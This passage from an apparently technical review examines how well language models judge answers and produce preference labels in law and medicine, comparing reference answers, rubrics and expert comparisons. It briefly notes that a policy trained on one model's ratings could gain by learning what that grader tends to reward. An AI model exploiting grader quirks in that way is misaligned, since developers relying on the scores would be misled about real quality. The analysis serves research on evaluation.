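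The 8-point lead on knowledge amounts to about 25 of 306 pairs and is consistent with how LegalOne was trained. Its first reinforcement learning task was to recite a legal provision given the name of the law or the article number, with a higher reward the closer it came to the original wording. A model that has memorised Article 22 has the knowledge to reject a fluent answer about some other article. LegalOne also beat DeepSeek-R1 on the knowledge pairs. DeepSeek-R1, a general model with more than 80 times as many parameters, scored 80.2%.

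The result for writing was the opposite. LegalOne was 16.5 points behind, or about 20 of 124 pairs, and scored little better than guessing. Its last reinforcement learning task was drafting legal documents, including indictments and defence pleadings, which make up 85 of the 124 pairs. Training it to write these documents evidently didn't teach it to compare them.

Poor legal judgment may be only part of the reason. LegalOne may also have lost track of the material and chosen by position. The writing prompts are more than four times as long as the benchmark's average, and the judge also has to read two drafts. Since the scores average both orders of each pair, a judge that always chose the first draft would get exactly 50%. Separate scores for the two orders would help to show whether LegalOne did this, but Huang and colleagues give only the average.

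Legal training looks less likely to cause general damage in an 8-billion-parameter model. In Li and colleagues' smallest model, with 1.7 billion parameters, adding the legal text before SFT lowered the score on grade-school mathematics from 62.6% to 49.0%. In their 8-billion-parameter model, the same step lowered the score only from 84.0% to 83.7%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 85.9%. None of their tests involved comparing two texts, so legal training could still have weakened that ability.

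Ding and colleagues tested models as judges of answers about medical images, and both medical and general models had trouble matching the experts. That result doesn't isolate the effect of medical training. LegalOne and Qwen3-8B make a cleaner comparison because they share a base model.

### Solving a problem and judging an answer to it

General models that do better on other tasks also tend to be better judges. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.96 between models' accuracy as judges and their scores on a general leaderboard with no judging tasks, based on the 12 models it tested that appear on that leaderboard. Leaving out three models whose versions didn't match lowers the correlation to 0.89. But better models tend to be better at most things, so the correlation doesn't show that a model judges answers to a question better because it can answer that question.

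In *Do Before You Judge*, Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) had each of 11 models answer questions from 21 tasks, then say whether other models' answers to the same questions were correct. On MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions from many subjects, Llama 3.1 405B scored 89 out of 100 as a judge on questions it had answered correctly and 33 on those it had answered incorrectly.

That gap isn't decisive, because a judge could produce one like it without using its knowledge. Suppose a judge calls every answer correct. It can solve 70 of 100 questions, mostly the easier ones, and the model being judged gets 60 of those 70 right but only 10 of the remaining 30. The judge's verdicts are then right on 86% of the questions it can solve and 33% of those it can't. Real judges also tend to call too many answers correct. Averaged over the tasks, Mistral Large 2 overstated the share of correct answers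 by 22 percentage points.

The researchers therefore calculated a *partial correlation*, which removes the effect of whether the other model was right. Let $G$ record whether the judge answers the question correctly, $J$ whether its verdict is correct, and $A$ whether the answer under judgment is correct. If $r$ is the ordinary correlation between two of these,

$$r_{GJ|A} = \frac{r_{GJ} - r_{GA}\,r_{JA}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{GA}^2)(1 - r_{JA}^2)}}$$

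The result was below 0.3 in 25 of 33 combinations of judge and dataset, and never exceeded 0.5. Lin and colleagues conclude that a model's ability to judge is largely independent of its ability to answer.

That seems too strong. For Llama 3.1 405B on MMLU-Pro, the figure was 0.28. If correctness varies about equally in the two tasks, the judge was right roughly 28 percentage points more often on questions it could answer than on those it couldn't, among answers of the same correctness. Knowledge helps a good deal, but other things matter more.

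In *S2J*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2025) counted how often models chose the worse of two answers to problems they could solve themselves. The error rate ranged from 14.9% to 35.2% across models, compared with 50% for guessing. When the prompt included the correct answer, every model's judging accuracy rose to about 95%. Models therefore misjudge answers both because they lack knowledge and because they fail to apply knowledge they have.

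The evidence from mathematics is poor, although the link between knowing a field and judging it should be easiest to see there. Zhang, Fu and Jin (2026), in *Is Mathematical Problem-Solving Expertise in Large Language Models Associated with Assessment Performance?*, asked GPT-4 and GPT-5 to find the first wrong step in worked solutions. Both models were 34 to 46 points more accurate on problems they had solved than on those they hadn't. However, their accuracy was 73% to 97% on correct solutions and only 5% to 10% on faulty ones. The comparison of solved and unsolved problems doesn't separate correct solutions from faulty ones, so part of the gap may arise because the problems the models solved came with correct solutions more often.

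The scoring also looks doubtful. In one published example, GPT-4 described the same mistake the human annotator had marked, about the signs of sine and cosine, but gave it as step 3 instead of step 2. The labels count steps from 0, and GPT-4 may have counted from 1. GPT-5's score of 30.5% on solving the harder problems is implausibly low too.

### Making a judge use what it knows

Sun and colleagues trained a judge to solve each problem before comparing the answers. Half of the reward depended on its solution and half on its verdict. Training on 20,000 preference pairs raised Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on four tests of reward models from 66.9% to 72.7%. They report that failures on solvable problems fell by 16.2%, compared with 6.9% when the reward depended only on the verdict. The method needs preference pairs, but for mathematics and factual questions the researchers could pair correct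 answers with incorrect ones without needing an expert to compare them.

Lin and colleagues tried a method that needs no training. They had the judge answer the question first, then put its answer in the judging prompt as a reference. The partial correlation between answering and judging rose by about 0.35 on average. Accuracy on MMLU-Pro improved only for judges that answered more than half of the questions correctly, because a judge with a wrong reference marks down correct answers.

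Using a model's own answers as references for judging ought to favour specialists. LegalOne scored 62% on a set of judicial exam questions and Qwen3-8B scored 45%, so LegalOne's answers would make better references. The accuracy a model needs before its references help will differ between tests, though, and a reference answer is less useful for judging a defence pleading, which can be good in many different ways.

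### Models as makers of preference labels

Developers already use models as judges on a large scale, mostly to produce AI feedback. They sample several answers to a prompt and give them to a judge model with instructions. The judge either picks the better of two answers or scores each answer separately, in which case the developer pairs a high-scoring answer with a low-scoring one. For their legal training set, Huang and colleagues prompted GPT-5.2 to score answers from 1 to 10, with 1 to 3 for seriously wrong answers, 4 to 6 for partly correct ones, 7 or 8 for mostly correct ones, and 9 or 10 for fully correct ones.

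Instruction data can also depend on a model's judgement. Li and colleagues had a general model mark each of LegalOne's legal reasoning examples on six scales, including logic, consistency and conciseness, and discarded any example with a mark below 7.

AI feedback is attractive because it is much cheaper than human feedback. Lambert estimates that a label costs less than $0.01 from a model and from $1 to more than $10 from a person. A $500,000 contract would buy 50,000 human labels at $10 each, or more than 50 million AI labels. At that price, the budget hardly limits the number of labels, and their quality matters far more.

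Lambert's rule of thumb is that AI feedback is less noisy but more biased than human labels. Noise is easier to deal with. If three doctors each give the right verdict 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently, their majority verdict will be right 78% of the time. Asking one model three times adds little if it makes the same mistake each time. A reward model trained on a million such labels will learn the mistake too.

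Using a different model as judge helps only if its mistakes are different. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it makes the same mistake as the model it is grading. Each judge therefore overrated models less accurate than itself. It also underrated more accurate models, because it marked them down for correct answers to questions it had got wrong. This is a serious limit on AI feedback in specialised fields. If the judge and the policy learned the same wrong drug dose in pretraining, the labels will reward that dose.

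Model judges' favouritism towards their own answers may be a smaller problem than developers fear, at least in law. Huang and colleagues looked at pairs of answers in which the judge had written one. Every judge they list chose its own answer less often than it would have if it had followed the human-checked labels.

### Preferences from role-play

When a model compares two answers, its verdict at least depends on those answers. In 2023, Cheng and colleagues made preference data without any such verdict. They wanted reward models for groups with different tastes, but real preferences from those groups were expensive to collect, so they told ChatGPT to act as an experienced practitioner in one of four domains: academia, business, entertainment, or literature and art.

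ChatGPT answered about 13,000 general questions in each of four roles, and the researchers kept the original answer to each question as a fifth version. For the business set, they labelled the business answer as chosen and paired it with each of the other four. They did the same for the other domains, which gave about 52,000 pairs per domain.

These labels can't represent correctness. When a question has an academic answer and a business answer, each set labels the answer from its own field as better, although both sets contain the same two texts. If one of the answers contains a factual error, one set still labels that answer as better.

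The academic answers were harder to read than the entertainment answers, averaging 51 against 65 on a readability scale where higher means easier, though the two sets were almost the same length. A reward model could therefore learn much of the academic preference by favouring difficult prose. The difference in style was reasonable for the researchers' purpose, since someone at a film seminar and someone in the film business may want different answers about the most valuable films. But a medical reward model built this way would learn to prefer answers that sound like a doctor's.

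### Agreement with doctors

Medicine has the most evidence on how closely model judges match experts. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) covers 49 studies, 43 with general-purpose judges and 6 with medically specialised ones. Agreement was high, between 0.82 and 0.93, on structured tasks such as checking documentation against yes-or-no criteria. On complex reasoning, models agreed with physicians about as often as physicians agreed with one another.

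*Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) compares eight judges with physicians on five clinical tasks. On one task, NEJM Healer, Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with physicians 82% of the time, while physicians agreed with each other 77% of the time. No model matched the physicians' level of agreement on all five tasks, and the smaller open models were generally further from it. The same judge could also be lenient on one task and strict on another.

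A model can agree with physicians more often than they agree with each other without knowing more than they do. Suppose the verdicts were yes or no, and each physician independently gave the profession's usual verdict 87% of the time. Two physicians would agree in $0.87^2 + 0.13^2 = 77\%$ of cases, while a judge that always gave the usual verdict would agree with each of them 87% of the time. A model can therefore reach 82% agreement by being more consistent than individual physicians, and it could still share any mistake most physicians make.

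Other studies reach more cautious conclusions. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) used 3,800 sets of answers with reference judgments from a panel of ten physicians. Strong LLM judges could approach the physicians' level of agreement, but they showed bias. They also rarely declined to give a verdict, which leaves developers without a simple way to send doubtful cases to a doctor.

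*AI Consilium* (2026) cites a study of real cases in which ratings from more than 400 physicians differed substantially from those of model judges. It also cites a comparison of five judges in which even the best judge matched clinicians on only some of eleven criteria. Combining several judges into a jury improved agreement only slightly, as one would expect if the judges make the same mistakes.

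Some of these disagreements matter less for preference data than for marking. If a judge gives every answer one mark too many, the order of the answers stays the same. *MedHELM* (2025) compares a jury of models with 20 clinicians after rescaling each rater's marks to remove such differences. Leniency does harm when it varies with the answer, for example when a judge is generous to confident prose and strict with answers that admit doubt.

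*AI Consilium* recommends checking a judge against physicians separately for each criterion, and the results from the five clinical tasks suggest checking each type of task as well. These checks need far fewer expert labels than training does. If the judge's true agreement with physicians is about 80%, a random sample of 400 pairs will usually measure it to within 4 percentage points. At $10 a label, each check would cost $4,000.

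## Reference answers and rubrics as a substitute for preference labels

A model judge can reject a wrong maximum dose for a drug if the developer puts the correct figure in its prompt, even if the model could not have produced that figure itself. Specialised fields have many accepted answers on record in good demonstrations, and a developer can use these as references for judging instead of training a model to imitate them. As in other AI feedback, a model still produces the labels, but it bases them on knowledge from the field.

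### A reference answer in the prompt

Huang and colleagues had a reference answer for every question in their legal benchmark. They gave each judge a question and two answers, then repeated the test with the reference answer added. The table shows the judges' accuracy in per cent on all 1,331 pairs and on the 124 pairs about legal writing.

| Judge | All pairs, no reference | All pairs, with reference | Writing, no reference | Writing, with reference |
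|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 86.9 | 91.8 | 82.7 | 85.5 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 80.7 | 83.4 | 71.8 | 66.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.5 | 88.7 | 77.4 | 83.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 77.8 | 86.1 | 75.4 | 78.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.7 | 82.3 | 70.6 | 69.0 |
| GPT-4o | 74.6 | 79.3 | 68.6 | 65.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.8 | 71.1 | 69.8 | 69.4 |

References improved every judge overall, and Qwen3-14B with references came within a point of Claude Opus 4.7 without them. The gains were largest on questions with a definite answer. GPT-5.2 rose from 78.9% to 93.9% on decision tasks such as predicting a prison sentence, while no judge gained more than 5 points on analysis.

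On writing, four of the seven judges did worse with references. Kimi-K2.5's score fell by 5 points, which is six or seven pairs, and GPT-4o's fell by four pairs, so both drops could be due to chance. Even so, references should help less with writing, because two good defence pleadings can rely on different arguments and the reference adds a third long document to an already long prompt.

The benchmark also favours this method, because Huang and colleagues built its labels from the same references. Annotators wrote the criteria for each question partly from its reference answer, and the students who checked the pairs compared the answers mainly on those criteria. In 137 of the 296 decision pairs, the automatic score depended only on how close each predicted sentence length was to the reference. If the reference is 36 months and the answers are 30 and 48, a judge that sees the reference can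 find the better answer by subtraction. This probably explains much of the gain on decision tasks. The circularity matters less for questions such as what Article 22 contains, where any lawyer would apply the same standard.

The wording of the prompt also matters. According to *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), earlier methods added a reference with little guidance on how to use it and brought only modest gains. The researchers instead told the judge to choose the answer that came closer to the reference in content and quality while still addressing the original request. In a second version, they told it to pick the answer most similar to the reference in meaning and style. That instruction suits a question about the text of a statute, but it could lead the judge to penalise a sound legal argument that differs from the reference.

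German examination law forbids examiners from marking a defensible, well-argued solution as wrong because it departs from the expected one, according to *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of how people and models grade legal answers. A single reference answer, however, describes only one route to a result. In one German benchmark, a judge given reference solutions disagreed with human graders most about presentation and about results that students had reached by another route.

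A grading scheme can be more useful than a sample solution because it specifies which steps earn marks and how many. Nagl reviews a study of German exams in which the scheme raised GPT-5's agreement with human graders more than the solution did, and the two together raised it most. But the same additions lowered GPT-5.1's agreement, and the study had only 87 scripts.

### Turning a reference answer into a score

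Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used models to convert reference answers into rubrics. A judge then decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and the score is the share of the total weight that the answer earns:

$$r(x, y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, c_j(x, y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $c_j$ is 1 if the answer meets that criterion and 0 if not. If the only criterion is that the final answer matches a key, the formula reduces to ordinary answer checking.

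One of Gunjal and colleagues' questions is how much sodium bicarbonate a 65-kilogram man with dangerously acidic blood should receive in the first four hours. In the reference answer, a full correction would take 780 mEq (milliequivalents, a unit of dose), but the recommended starting dose is about 150 mEq because correcting the acidity too quickly can cause harm. A model turned this answer into seven criteria. In training, they gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and pitfalls to avoid 0.9.

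Of two invented answers, Answer A recommends 150 mEq and explains the danger of correcting too quickly, but shows no calculation. Answer B shows the full calculation, quotes the patient's values and describes the acidosis as severe enough to need caution. It mentions that doctors often start with less, but recommends all 780 mEq without discussing the risk.

| Criterion, shortened | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
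|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the correct formula | 1.0 | No | Yes |
| Recommends about 150 mEq in the first four hours | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| Explains why the first correction is only partial | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| Shows the steps to 780 mEq, then notes the lower dose | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Interprets the result as severe acidosis that needs caution | 0.3 | No | Yes |
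| Avoids recommending the full dose without mentioning the risk | 0.9 | Yes | No |
| **Score** | 5.3 | 2.6 / 5.3 = 0.49 | 2.7 / 5.3 = 0.51 |

Answer B wins, although its dose is more than five times the recommended one and a doctor comparing the two would immediately choose A. The model that wrote the rubric had also given each criterion a weight between −1 and 5. B would still win with those weights, by 12 points to 9, because points for good working can offset a dangerous conclusion in a weighted sum.

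Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single rating from 1 to 10, which lets the judge treat the dose as decisive. This version gave the best results overall, though its ratings are harder to audit than a sum of scores for each criterion.

### Rubrics as rewards

These ratings were the rewards in reinforcement learning for Qwen2.5-7B. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and GPT-4o-mini rated them. The main medical set had about 20,000 questions, each with an average of 7.5 criteria that GPT-4o wrote from reference answers. On the medical test HealthBench, the best rubric method scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than training on ratings made without a rubric.

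A smaller experiment compared different uses of expert material. The researchers trained on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested on 1,000 others.

| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| SFT on expert answers | 20.4% |
| Ratings without a reference or rubric | 23.9% |
| Ratings against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Ratings with a rubric that a model wrote without a reference | 32.0% |
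| Ratings with a rubric that a model wrote from a reference | 35.9% |
| Ratings with a rubric that physicians wrote | 34.8% |

Training a policy by judging its answers against reference answers worked much better than training it to imitate expert answers, and converting the references into rubrics added another 4 points. Rubrics that a model wrote from references did about as well as rubrics from physicians. These results strongly support the idea that a field's existing answers can replace much of its missing preference data.

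The size of the advantage over SFT is less certain. GPT-4o-mini rated the answers in training and also graded the final test, so the policy could gain by learning what that model tends to reward. HealthBench also scores answers by rubric, which suits a policy trained on rubrics. On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test where neither problem arises, rubric training beat plain ratings by only a relative 7%. The table also shows the weakest rubric method beating ratings against a reference by just 0.3 points, although Gunjal and colleagues claim it clearly beat them.

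Changing the weights made little difference in their tests. Removing the category labels raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8%, while removing the pitfalls left it unchanged. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered it to 34.9%. The researchers suspect that the pitfalls had no effect because a model cannot easily predict which mistakes will matter most. Experts are better placed to predict this.

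### Criteria from physicians

OpenAI released HealthBench in 2025. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), 262 physicians wrote its 48,562 criteria, which cover 5,000 conversations with a median of 11 criteria each. GPT-4.1 grades the answers, and it agreed with doctors about as often as they agreed with one another, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. That is a modest standard, given how often physicians disagreed in Borgohain and Mariathas's analysis of HealthBench.

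In September 2024, doctors could still improve older models' answers by editing them, but the answers doctors wrote unaided scored lowest. By April 2025, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1 outscored the doctors. This may be partly because a long answer can meet more criteria than a doctor's brief reply. Criteria can still be useful after a model's answers score higher than an expert's demonstrations, because a doctor can list what an answer must contain without writing a better one.

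A high average score can hide serious failures. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that leading models doubled their average HealthBench score within a year, but that their worst-case performance was a third lower than their average. HealthBench also lets points on one criterion offset failure on another, as in the bicarbonate example.

*ProMedical* deals with this problem by treating safety as a veto. Its rubrics have weighted criteria for medical accuracy, bonus criteria for qualities such as empathy, and safety criteria. When comparing two answers, the method prefers the one with fewer safety violations and considers accuracy only if they tie. For reinforcement learning, it uses the reward

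$$r = \mathrm{clip}(S_1 + \alpha S_2,\ 0,\ 1+\beta) - \lambda S_3$$

where $S_1$ is the weighted accuracy score, $S_2$ the number of bonus criteria met and $S_3$ the number of safety violations. The clip keeps the first part between 0 and $1+\beta$. Because $\lambda$ is at least $1+\beta$, one violation cancels the highest possible positive score. If recommending the full 780 mEq counted as a violation, answer B could score no more than 0.

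Gemini 3 Pro drafted the rubrics for about 50,000 training samples. Medical professionals corrected batches of 500, and the team added the corrected versions to the prompt as examples for the next batch. Experts eventually approved 96.4% of the drafts they checked. GPT-4.1 then marked which criteria each answer met, and its marks matched those of experts 93.2% of the time.

The team trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on these data and tested it on 795 samples that licensed physicians had judged. Each sample had about seven criteria left after the team removed those that didn't distinguish between the answers. Overall, the reward model picked the better answer in 86.6% of cases, compared with 78.6% for DeepSeek-R1 and 76.4% for GPT-5. But on accuracy criteria alone, GPT-5 was slightly ahead, with 92.1% against 90.3%. The reward model's advantage came from safety, where the test has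 only 230 comparisons.

Training Qwen3-8B with the reward model raised its overall accuracy by 22.3% and its safety compliance by 21.7%. The team measured these gains on its own benchmark, which it built with the same rubric method, so training and testing used the same standard for a good answer. The team also reports better results on HealthBench than with earlier medical preference data.

### Rubrics that the judge writes itself

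In medicine, even rubrics that a model wrote without a reference answer beat plain ratings by 8 points. In law, Huang and colleagues asked five judges to write a short rubric for each question before comparing the answers. Four judges' scores changed by less than 1.5 points, while Kimi-K2.5's fell from 80.7% to 71.8%.

Huang and colleagues think that human-written legal criteria are specific to the task, while model-written criteria are generic and emphasise clarity or completeness. In their example about an unpaid fine, the human-written rubric requires a surcharge of 3% a day, capped at the original amount. A model judge that lacks the rate can't write that criterion. It can require "the correct surcharge", but this adds no information.

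This explains why the rubrics didn't help, but not why the accuracy of one judge, Kimi-K2.5, fell from 71.8% to 53.2% on writing, which is close to guessing. Most judges were limited to 4,096 output tokens, so Kimi-K2.5 may sometimes have used them up on the rubric and reasoning before reaching a verdict.

The medical result may depend less on medical knowledge than it seems. Rubrics from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model led to a score of 31.9%, close to the 32.7% from a Qwen model ten times its size, though GPT-4o's rubrics reached 34.2%. A checklist may simply make a judge more consistent when it rates one answer at a time. The legal judges had less to gain because they already had a second answer for comparison.

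### How the experts' work changes

A rubric lets a developer reuse an expert's judgment on answers that don't exist yet. A judge can use it to rank up to 120 pairs from 16 answers to one question, then apply it again to the next model's answers. An ordinary preference label covers only the two texts the expert read, and becomes less useful as models change.

Writing a good rubric is expensive, though. Nagl reports that experts spent about three hours on each item and its rubric in PLawBench, a set of practical legal tasks in Chinese. At the $120 an hour in the earlier cost example, that is $360, the price of two to twelve preference pairs. Writing 20,000 rubrics at this price would cost $7.2 million. A rubric also applies to only one question, whereas a reward model trained on pairs can score answers to new questions.

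Converting reference answers into rubrics can greatly reduce this cost, but experts still have to supply what the references leave out. As Nagl points out, a model solution doesn't specify how many points each step deserves, which alternatives are equally good or which mistakes are worst. A preference label reflects some of these judgments without the expert having to state them, but a rubric requires someone to write them down. *ProMedical* shows how a small group of experts might do this by correcting drafts, but notes that the approach is harder to apply where doctors disagree about the right treatment.

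Rubrics also need maintenance. A change in the law can make a criterion wrong, and a criterion that every new model meets no longer helps rank answers. If an examiner finds a fault in a rubric while marking, Nagl recommends correcting it and regrading every script with the new version. A developer can have a model do the regrading cheaply, but an expert still has to notice the fault.

### What a direct comparison catches

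An expert comparing two answers can reject one for a single serious mistake, regardless of the rest. A rubric score will reflect that mistake only if the rubric's author anticipated it and gave it enough weight. Nagl describes a Polish study in which a model judge, given the examiners' criteria and the correct legal analysis, scored three model-written judgments between 85 and 90 out of 100. The examiners had failed all three for fundamental errors, with scores from 8 to 37.

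An unexpected but correct route causes the opposite error. Suppose step A is worth 4 points and step B, which arises only if the answer to A is yes, is worth 6. A student who gives a defensible "no" at A has no reason to attempt B. Scoring that student out of 10 gives 40%, while scoring out of 4 gives full marks for less work. Neither rule is clearly fair, so the examiner has to decide how to compare the two routes. Someone comparing whole answers can judge which is better argued without setting such a rule.

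Rubrics can also miss differences in depth. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) recruited 51 practising lawyers to assess answers to 30 tasks from commercial legal practice. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the answers at three quality levels, following instructions that varied traits such as analytical depth, precision and willingness to take a position. For each task, a lawyer either scored answers with an expert-written rubric or compared them in pairs.

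The lawyers preferred the higher-quality answer in 66.9% of direct comparisons. Rubric scores put it ahead only 54.2% of the time, counting ties as half. The median time was 1.9 minutes for a comparison and 4.7 minutes for a rubric score. Yang and colleagues found that answers from different quality levels received the same score on individual criteria about three quarters of the time.

The better answers were also longer, and people often favour length. The team therefore collected 300 more comparisons in which it reversed which answer was longer, and estimated that about 66% of the lawyers' advantage over guessing was associated with length. Without that part, their success rate would be about 56%, little better than the rubrics' 54%. The correction may go too far, since a careful legal answer often needs space for exceptions. The rubric scores have also had no similar correction. This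 is reasonable evidence that lawyers notice qualities these rubrics miss, but the original gap exaggerates how much.

Developers who use rubrics can keep some of the benefits of comparison. *CriterAlign* (2026) tested how well a model judge could predict people's preferences between two pieces of code. When the judge scored each answer separately against the criteria, it matched only 47.5% to 50.3% of human choices. When it compared both answers on each criterion, accuracy rose to 61.8%, although a judge with no criteria reached 60.4%. Removing criteria whose verdict changed with the order of the answers, along with other refinements, raised accuracy to 66.3%.

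A small set of expert comparisons can also show what a rubric lacks. If a doctor prefers answer A to answer B in the bicarbonate example but B scores higher on the rubric, the developer can ask the doctor why and, on learning that B's dose is dangerous, make that dose a veto. That one comparison then makes the scoring of every later answer to the question more accurate.
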